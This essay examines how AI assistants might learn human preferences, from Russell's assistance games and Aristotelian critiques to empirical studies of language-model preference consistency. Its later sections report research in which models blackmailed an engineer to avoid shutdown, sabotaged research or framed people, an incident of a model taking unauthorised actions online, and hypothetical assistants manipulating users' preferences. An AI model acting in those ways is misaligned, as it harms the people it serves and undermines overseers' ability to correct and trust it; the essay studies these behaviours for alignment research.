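Stuart Russell, who criticised the practice of giving machines fixed objectives, has proposed building machines that start out uncertain about what their owners want. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles for them: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what these are, and it learns about them from what people do. Owners who had ordered too many paperclips could correct such a machine more easily than one with a fixed objective. If they told it that they needed only 100, it would treat this as information about what it was already trying to achieve, so it would have no reason to resist.

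Researchers study such machines using "assistance games", in which a person knows what each outcome is worth to her and a machine must maximise that value without knowing what it is. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that a machine with this uncertainty never does worse in expectation by letting the person switch it off. If she reaches for the switch, she probably has information about her preferences that the machine lacks.

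Russell follows economists in assuming that a person's preferences among gambles over complete futures give her a utility function. The machine's task is to find that function and help her maximise it.

### Learning from four lunches

Suppose an assistant orders lunch for Harriet. It thinks she is equally likely to prefer burgers (burger 1, salad 0) or salads (salad 1, burger 0). People sometimes choose things they don't prefer, so the assistant also needs a model of human error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, called Boltzmann rationality:

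P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice).

When β is 0, people choose at random, and as β rises they become more likely to choose what is best for them. If β is about 1.1, Harriet chooses her preferred lunch three-quarters of the time.

She has a burger on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and a salad on Thursday. The probability of these choices is

- 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 27/256 if she prefers burgers;
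- 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/256 if she prefers salads.

The first is nine times the second, so the assistant is now 90% confident that she prefers burgers. Ordering one has an expected utility of 0.9. If she would answer truthfully and a question would annoy her by only 0.05, asking first has an expected utility of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the assistant asks. An assistant that was certain about her preferences would gain nothing by asking.

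The calculation assumes that Harriet had the same utility function all week. If she saw her doctor on Wednesday evening and now prefers salads, the assistant will treat Thursday's lunch as a slip. She would have to choose salads three days in a row to bring the odds back to even. Russell wants machines to follow people's preferences as they change. To do that, the assistant would also need a model of when preferences change, and it would have to decide whether Thursday's salad was a slip or the result of a new preference.

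The assistant also has to assume that Harriet usually chooses what she prefers. If we set β at −1.1, so that she chooses the *worse* lunch three-quarters of the time, the same four lunches make it 90% likely that she prefers salads. This theory is implausible, but her choices can't rule it out. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that favouring simpler theories doesn't rule it out either. Russell similarly points out that if a machine assumed chess players never made mistakes, it might conclude that the loser had wanted to lose.

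Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention. It would expect mistakes mainly where a decision is hard or hurried, and it would give more weight to choices people thought about longer. This assumption is a reasonable way to interpret Harriet, but the assistant can't learn it from her lunches. As with Maurice's holidays, we need some idea of what the person is trying to do before we can infer anything about her preferences from her choices.

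### Ebenezer, who wants money

Some people don't seem to want the right things, even when they make no mistakes. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, ask how an assistant should treat them. They compare Russell's economic model of a person with an Aristotelian one, in which being rational includes having good ends.

Russell, on the other side, cites Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Sparks and Wright reply that Aristotle meant working out which actions would *constitute* an end, whereas deliberation in the economic model means finding actions that would cause it. An orator who wins over his audience by manipulation has not achieved what Aristotle would count as an orator's end. On this reading, nobody can deliberate well in pursuit of a bad end.

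Their first example is Ebenezer, who is obsessed with money. He works tirelessly and neglects his relationships and other interests, and all his behaviour is consistent with preferring money to these things. An assistant built on the economic model would check carefully that he wasn't confused about what he wanted. If he wasn't, it would infer that he preferred being rich, regardless of the harm it did, and help him get rich.

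An assistant built on the Aristotelian model would assume that the miser was aiming at what is good for him. It would take his true objective to be wealth in Aristotle's sense, meaning the right amount of money, handled in the right way and compatible with the rest of a good life. It would help him pursue that, and might refuse to help him earn more at his family's expense.

Sparks and Wright admit that it is odd to say Ebenezer's true aim is something he plainly doesn't want, so they distinguish interpreting a person's aims from assisting with them. We might give Ebenezer complete authority over how his aims are interpreted, but not over how he is assisted. Russell himself rejects perfectly "loyal" machines, since they would help their owners harm other people. Sparks and Wright add that whole societies can prefer bad ends, and a machine that judged what was good only by human preferences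 would have no grounds for withholding its help.

A defender of the consistency view can use the same distinction to say that the assistant should interpret Ebenezer as preferring money, because he does, and that whether to help him is a moral question about assistants. An assistant could refuse to help him without implying that he was irrational, just as an accountant can turn down a client. The distinction makes the Aristotelian assistant's behaviour easier to defend, but it weakens the argument that we need an Aristotelian theory of rationality to justify that behaviour.

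The Aristotelian approach to interpretation is more plausible when people's aims are vague. Most people want fulfilling relationships and professional success without knowing exactly what these would involve. To help someone find a fulfilling relationship, an assistant would need some idea of what makes one fulfilling, and it could hardly learn this just by counting how often she went on dates.

### Sherlock, who wants to stop

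Sherlock keeps taking a drug although he judges that he shouldn't. He knows it gets in the way of his other aims, and no overwhelming desire forces him to take it. Aristotle called this kind of weakness *akrasia*.

Sparks and Wright think the economic assistant might either believe what Sherlock says and help him quit, or infer from his behaviour that he prefers the drug and help him come to terms with that. The Aristotelian assistant would take his judgement as the guide to his aims and treat his drug-taking as a failure of self-control, so it would help him act on his judgement.

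The lunch example shows how much the assistant's conclusions depend on its model of error. Suppose Sherlock takes the drug 30 days in a row. If the assistant expects only random slips, as it did with Harriet, each day triples the odds that he prefers the drug, and after a month they are about 200 trillion to one. If it assumes instead that craving leads people to take the drug whether or not they prefer it, it learns almost nothing from those 30 days. Russell counts requests and commands as evidence too, so Sherlock's plea for help could then settle whether he prefers the drug.

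An economic assistant can therefore model Sherlock correctly, but only if its designers have already decided that his cravings are a source of error. Amartya Sen suggested using second-order preferences to describe people like Sherlock, who wants the drug but doesn't want to want it. Designers would still have to make that decision if, as Sparks and Wright argue, the economic model gives us no reason to side with the second-order preference. If the only fault is that the two preferences conflict, the assistant could remove it equally well by teaching Sherlock to be happy about his habit.

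Russell has a partial answer in *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines Harriet wanting to change her preferences so that she wants cake less. He says she already prefers a future with less cake, and really wants her behaviour to reflect that preference better. Similarly, Sherlock may have just one preference between complete futures, for the one without the drug, and a habit that makes it hard for him to act on that preference.

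This is probably the best account of Sherlock that a consistency theorist can give, and it fits many real addicts. But it assumes that his view of his life as a whole is better evidence of his preference than what he does each evening. Someone else might disapprove of their own harmless pleasure because of a strict upbringing, and we might then hope the disapproval would fade. The assistant could ask which side each of them would take after reflection, which is the test that defenders of the procedural view applied to the fox and his grapes.

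### Carnegie, who gives without pleasure

Carnegie gives large sums to charity because he believes he should, though parting with his money pains him. Aristotle would call him continent but not virtuous, since he does the right thing without the right feelings. Sparks and Wright's Aristotelian assistant would help him become someone who gives gladly.

The economic assistant observes a man who judges that he should give, and who does give. It would infer that he prefers giving, help him give efficiently, and find nothing to correct. If it modelled his reluctance as a first-order preference against giving, it would find a conflict, but it could again resolve the conflict in either direction, for instance by persuading him to keep his money.

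Carnegie is a weaker example than Sherlock. If complete futures include how he feels, he can rank giving gladly above giving painfully, and he very likely does. An economic assistant that knew this would offer the same help as the Aristotelian one. They would offer different help only if Carnegie didn't want to enjoy giving, perhaps because he thought a gift should hurt. Then the Aristotelian assistant would still see a flaw in his character, while the economic one would leave him alone.

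Sparks and Wright also describe Emma, a romantic who acts on whims. She gives money to one person in need and ignores the next, without thinking about why. Both assistants would encourage her to reflect, the economic one to help her discover the stable preferences it assumes she has, and the Aristotelian one to teach her which ends are good. If Emma has no settled preferences, like many of the people in the choice blindness experiments, the economic assistant might create preferences while trying to discover them.

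### Control, paternalism and feasibility

An assistant that corrects people's ends seems to take control away from them. Sparks and Wright consider replying that coercion might be acceptable if the machine understood our good better than we do, since we would agree with it if we were fully rational. But they prefer to answer that people know things about the human good that a machine can learn only from them. For example, only a courageous person knows exactly what to do in the face of fear, and only a compassionate person knows how best to comfort someone. A machine trying to learn what virtue is could therefore never simply ignore what people do and believe.

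This gives humanity as a whole some influence over the machine, but it gives Ebenezer less. Sparks and Wright say the machine shouldn't learn about the good from people who are obviously vicious or weak-willed, and the machine may well count him among them.

Sparks and Wright take the charge of paternalism more seriously. Ebenezer may have a right to decide what is good for him even if he decides badly, and what he would agree to if he were wiser doesn't count as consent. Reasonable people also disagree about what a good life is, so many would object to a machine that imposed one answer. The simplest reply is that nobody wants an assistant to help people pursue harmful ends, so it must have some conception of what is good for them. But Sparks and Wright concede that a much thinner conception might be enough. The machine could follow John Stuart Mill's principle and defer to people except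 when they would harm others.

If the miser harms nobody else, an assistant that followed Mill would help him get rich. Sparks and Wright suggest that a thin version of Aristotelianism might also be enough, but they admit that it might differ little from Mill's view. Their case against Ebenezer's end may still be sound, but it doesn't show that his assistant should act on it.

The last objection is that nobody knows how to build the Aristotelian assistant. An economic assistant already has the hard task of inferring preferences from choices, and the Aristotelian one must also work out how the things people choose contribute to a good life. Sparks and Wright answer that the economic model appeals partly because it is formally rigorous, and that nobody has yet developed comparable tools for the alternative. With such tools, the problem might be manageable. They also point out that economists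 developed their model to predict what people do in markets, which is a different job from an assistant's.

### What a utility function leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, without relying on Aristotle or a theory of the good life, that people construct their preferences from reasons and evaluative judgements, such as the judgement that a film is beautiful or that a remark would be dishonest. A utility function records which option a person prefers but not why. Without the reasons, the assistant has little basis for predicting what the person will prefer among new kinds of options. If Harriet avoids burgers for her health, she will probably avoid pies too, but if she avoids burgers out of concern for animals, she may be happy with a cheese pie.

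They propose modelling a decision in three stages, which they call "evaluate, commensurate, decide".

1. The person judges each option separately by each value that matters to her.
2. She weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can in that context, which may leave some options unranked.
3. She chooses in a way that roughly fits the resulting preferences.

One of their examples is a person choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She can easily say which option is better for freedom and which is better for security, but if she can't weigh freedom against security, the second stage gives no ranking. An assistant that had fitted a utility function to her earlier choices would rank the options anyway, whereas one that modelled all three stages could detect that she hadn't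 formed a preference yet.

Dietrich and List's model also derives preferences from reasons, but each ranking in it is complete. A consistency theorist could accept most of the three-stage model, including the gaps, if she gives up completeness. She can treat the person's values as further attitudes that have to fit together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go beyond her view when they complain that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They want machines that can reason about this and suggest starting from existing formal logics of argument and obligation, though combining those logics with machine learning is still a research programme.

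They also think designers should stop treating anyone's preferences as the target. A general-purpose assistant should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant, according to standards that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed. They suggest that a good assistant

- doesn't presume to know exactly what someone wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another;
- helps her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer;
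- gives her values priority over a passing request where the two conflict, and lets those values develop without manipulating them;
- respects other people, and may refuse to harm them.

This ideal avoids some of the trouble with paternalism, because people can agree about how an assistant should behave while disagreeing about how to live. For the same reason, it doesn't settle what to do about Ebenezer. A good assistant would look for values behind his love of money, such as security or independence, and might point out that he already has enough for both. If he values money for its own sake, the assistant should, under this ideal, respect that. Doing otherwise would require a further judgement about which values deserve respect.

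### When the assistant changes what someone wants

So far, the assistant has had to discover what people want, but it may also change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If its designers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that would once have horrified her.

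In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob's assistant can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores each showing at −100. But a single showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores later showings at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. The table gives the totals over three days.

| Whose scores count | Show conspiracy theories every day | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
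| Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 |

Under two of the three rules, the assistant should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The rule that uses his initial scores gives the right answer here, but it would be a bad general policy. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the assistant arrived, the assistant would work to keep him one. The rule would also fail Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Going by his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is.

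Carroll and colleagues examine five more rules, and find a flaw in each:

- Use the preferences the person would have had without the assistant. Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet, so it still pushes him into poetry.
- Maximise satisfaction day by day, but never alter how preferences would have developed. This excludes good influences, such as a teacher's, and may leave the assistant unable to do anything.
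- Look only one step ahead. The assistant will then offer clickbait that people enjoy now and later resent.
- Choose one set of preferences as the correct one. Someone has to decide which.
- Act only in ways that every version of the person would find at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, this leaves only doing nothing.

They also point out that the numbers in the table fit another story, in which the assistant plays Bob difficult music that he dislikes at first and comes to love. Many people would think this influence was good for him. Bob's utility functions therefore don't capture the difference between the music and the conspiracy theories. A defender of the reasons view can explain it by saying that the music is worth loving and the conspiracy theories aren't worth believing.

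The consistency theorist can reply that Bob may also have preferences about how his preferences change. He may welcome an education in music but not a campaign of misinformation. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such preferences directly, and that adding them might help to distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation. In *Human Compatible*, Russell similarly suggests that machines could learn which *processes* of change people accept, such as travelling, debating or spending time alone in thought. A person can welcome these without knowing where they will lead, so the assistant isn't steering her towards a preference it has chosen.

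This would protect Bob as long as he had such preferences before the assistant started and it didn't change them too. It is less helpful when someone's preferences about change are part of the problem. Suppose the assistant suggests that Ebenezer spend a year abroad. He refuses, because the trip would be expensive and might make him care less about money. His preferences are consistent at both levels. If the assistant respects them, he will stay at his desk, and if it tries to change his mind, it will need a reason that he doesn't yet care about.

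## Language models: measured consistency and training on reasons

Ebenezer's assistant is imaginary, but many of the assistants people use are language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, then train it further to give the sort of answers they want. Unlike the designers of the paperclip machine, they never write down a utility function for it. The trained model might still choose consistently, or its answer to one question might have little to do with its answer to the next. To find out, researchers ask it many questions and compare the answers. When they say a model "prefers" something, they mean only that it tends to choose it.

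### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two possible states of the world they would prefer, drawing the pairs from 500 short descriptions. These included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. The models had to reply only "A" or "B". Because a model's answers vary, the researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders. The 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, so the researchers tested only some, concentrating on pairs where the preference seemed close and on outcomes they had rarely compared.

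They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The chance that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that $10, a kayak and a horse have average utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that every variance is 1/2. The language model should then choose the kayak over $10 about 84% of the time, the horse over the kayak equally often, and the horse over $10 about 98% of the time. If predictions like these match answers that the researchers kept out of the fitting, a single set of utilities describes the model's choices well.

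Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became more capable, as measured by the models' scores on a standard exam of general knowledge. A model that answered by tossing a coin would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

The researchers also offered gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility of each gamble with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the models had to estimate the odds themselves, as with the winner of an election. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

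So the more capable models came closer to satisfying the axioms, although nobody had built the axioms into them. Some of their preferences were ugly. For example, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences would be reversed. That fits Bostrom's prediction about goals, though Mazeika and colleagues don't take it as evidence that the models resist such changes.

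### Does averaging find a ranking or make one?

When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 on offer, it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. The researchers conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick. They therefore average the two orders and record such a pair as a tie. In support, they report that utilities fitted to the averages predict a model's other answers better.

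A chooser who had no ranking of the money and the car might answer in the same way. The test with the egg and the wedding album was whether one extra dollar would create a preference. The steps from $1,000 to $3,000 and $10,000 are much too large for that test, so we can't tell from these answers whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has a gap in its ranking, and recording a tie doesn't distinguish between the two.

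In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) raise the more serious objection that averaging can create a ranking the model never followed. They gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or the duty not to cause physical harm, and asked which violation was worse. Testing each model at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation produced 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, the model's more likely answers fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair.

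Reversing the order within each pair changed the results in 26 of the 30 cases that Wasson and colleagues could compare. In one case, the model Grok ranked physical harm first in its list of wrongs, then second from the bottom after the reversal. Yet when the researchers averaged all the results, four of the five models had tidy and very similar rankings. For three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any of the model's separate sets.

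Indifference could explain some of this. A model with no strong preference between two stories may lean towards whichever comes first, and so tend to reverse its ranking when the order is reversed. If so, it has few firm views about which wrongs are worse, and the tidy averages rest on slight leanings. Wasson and colleagues also measured the first word of each reply, before the model could reason, so their results may underrate models that think before answering.

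### Improving an option that already wins

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may not predict choices among new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, keeping the 100 sets that passed their checks. A model that prefers a law protecting the press to a new national park should also prefer a stronger press law to the park. They compared all seven versions of each outcome with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, repeating each pairing 20 times. A model passed a comparison with an unrelated outcome if its rate of choosing the original outcome never fell as that outcome improved.

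| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over all the set-ups was 59.5%. But when the models saw two versions of the same outcome side by side, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. They could recognise an improvement and still choose the improved option less often when it was paired with something else. In the worst cases, a model prefers A to B, and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A.

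The pass rates are hard to interpret. A drop of one choice in twenty is enough to fail, so an essentially consistent model with slightly noisy answers would often fail. But a model that ignored the improvements would pass, because its choice rate would never fall. This may partly explain Opus 4.6's high score. Its choices hardly changed on average between the weakest and strongest versions, and with reasoning on it showed a reliable trend in only 58% of comparisons, fewer than any other set-up.

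Ajayi and colleagues found that consistency did not increase steadily with model size, although Mazeika's results suggest it would. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent. Consistency also depended on the subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the comparisons about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 are newer than the models in the table and may do better.

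Models seem most consistent when the options differ in a few measurable ways. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models investments described only by their expected return and risk. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to a different place on the list or adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model favoured it, much as the inferior CD player made shoppers more willing to buy the Sony.

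Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found significant intransitivity in seven models even when they held wording and order fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, an OpenAI model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model learns several consistent rankings from people who disagree, and that different answers draw on different rankings.

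The evidence for this explanation is mixed, though it is attractive for moral questions. Wasson and colleagues tested whether each of 60 sets of choices could come from a mixture of rankings, and only 13 passed. Chawla and colleagues also needed nearly five rankings to describe one small model's answers about which American cities have more people, and conflicting values can't explain that.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. If Harriet's assistant relied on such judgements to estimate her preferences, its estimates could be inconsistent even if her preferences weren't.

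### Preferences that don't motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether the preferences measured in this way affect anything else a model does. The utilities they fitted to the choices of seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. A panel of other models judged the work without seeing the promise.

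If a model worked harder for outcomes it preferred, the judges should have favoured that work. They did so in 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is close to chance. The models could have done better, because the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the instructions urged the models to try hard.

A conscientious human translator might also do equally good work whichever charity stood to benefit. But the models did worse when winning would fund something harmful, and their work then beat work done for no stated cause only 40.5% of the time. Quinn's radio man had an urge to act without seeing any good in the action, whereas these models rank one outcome above another but, in this experiment, didn't try harder for the better one.

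### Teaching a model why

The effect of the harmful causes shows that a consideration can change what a model does even when its measured preferences seem idle. For the reasons view, it helps to separate three claims about a model:

- its choices are consistent with one another;
- its choices change when people give it reasons;
- it responds to those reasons because they are good ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that choices change with reasons. The researchers began with three fictional tests in which Claude could protect itself or advance its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, Claude reads emails saying that the company will shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials across the tests.

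The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar situations in which an AI behaves well. The researchers also tried answers that discussed the ethics of the situation, and quite different conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and asks for advice. Dataset sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size of dataset | Misbehaviour in the tests |
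|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% comes closest to isolating the effect of reasons, since the situations were of the same kind and the AI behaved well in both datasets. But the researchers got the ethical reasoning by temporarily instructing Claude to value things such as honesty, openness and human decision-making, so the answers probably differed in attitude as well as explanation.

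The advice worked with far less text and also did better on a separate, broader assessment of the model's behaviour. But advice about ethics wasn't enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe in *Claude's Constitution* as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

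Researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories in which AIs behave well and the narrator explains their thinking. None of the stories was about blackmail, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence that they had not just learned to recite it.

Training can change a model's preferences without giving it any reasons. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have whatever attitude to risk they chose. Mazeika and colleagues trained one on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A change in behaviour after training on reasons is therefore weak evidence that the reasons caused it, unless the same training without them does worse. Kutasov's comparison gives some evidence that it does.

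### How far the lessons carry

A person who understands why blackmail is wrong should also see what is wrong with related acts that nobody has mentioned. Training a model on cases like those in the test doesn't seem to produce much of this ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but according to Kutasov and colleagues, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on. Anthropic had used its newer methods on Opus 4.5, but it had made other improvements too, so training on reasons can't account for the whole difference.

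Other results are less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and the two kinds of document led to similar scores in realistic conversations and tasks. In Kutasov's experiments, by contrast, the benefits of the constitution documents survived later training.

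The documents, models and later training all differed, so the OpenAI result doesn't refute Kutasov's. Lindsey's statement is also compatible with the OpenAI result, because a method can generalise better than direct training but still not very far. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on older Claude models and tested a limited range of misconduct. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a security test.

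Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and some similar incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. If a model's reasoning is motivated, the reasons it gives may be excuses for what it was going to do anyway. The models that blackmailed the engineer often gave reasons too, such as their duty to serve American interests. Like the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down, a model can fluently give reasons that didn't lead to its choice.

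### Good reasons and bad ones

The evidence suggests that language models' preferences are consistent to a limited extent, which varies with the subject and how researchers ask. It also suggests that training on reasons can change what a model does. It doesn't establish that the model responds to the reasons because they are good, since Kutasov and colleagues had no comparison group trained on bad reasons.

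The ethical explanations might work by showing the model what sort of character to imitate. A model that has read millions of stories could learn that characters who talk thoughtfully about honesty don't usually blackmail people. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. The reasons against blackmail don't depend on the blackmailer's name, so at least some of the model's good behaviour depended on something other than those reasons. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap persisted in Opus 4.5.

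To test whether the quality of the reasons matters, researchers could train three copies of a model on the same examples of good conduct. The first would also be trained on sound explanations, such as that blackmail uses a person's fear to control him. The second would get equally long and confident explanations that were absurd, such as that blackmail is wrong because the emails arrived on a Tuesday. The third would get neutral text of the same length. If the absurd explanations reduced misconduct as much as the sound ones, the quality of the reasons would not explain the reduction. Nielsen and Rehbeck used reversed axioms as a similar control in their experiments on people.

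If the sound explanations worked better, the researchers would still need new cases where following the reason and copying the conduct lead to different actions. Suppose the examples taught the model not to reveal private medical information, and explained that people are entitled to decide who knows about their health. In a new case, a patient asks the model to send her records to her doctor. A model that had learned only the conduct would refuse, while one that followed the reason would send them. The model that followed the reason should also refuse if the request came from someone pretending to be the patient. Changes that don't affect the reason, such as the patient's name or the order of the emails, should not change its response.

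A model could pass all these tests because its training had taught it which reasons its designers approve of. To rule that out, the designers would have to include a bad reason among the ones they endorsed and see whether the model came to reject it without correction. If the model rejected it because the bad reason conflicted with others it had learned, a consistency theorist could explain the change as she explains Savage's. A harder case for her would be a model trained entirely on the writings of the fanatic who would sacrifice everything to keep his sect pure. If the model understood those writings perfectly, found no contradiction in them, and still concluded that purity wasn't worth the suffering, consistency alone could not explain why.
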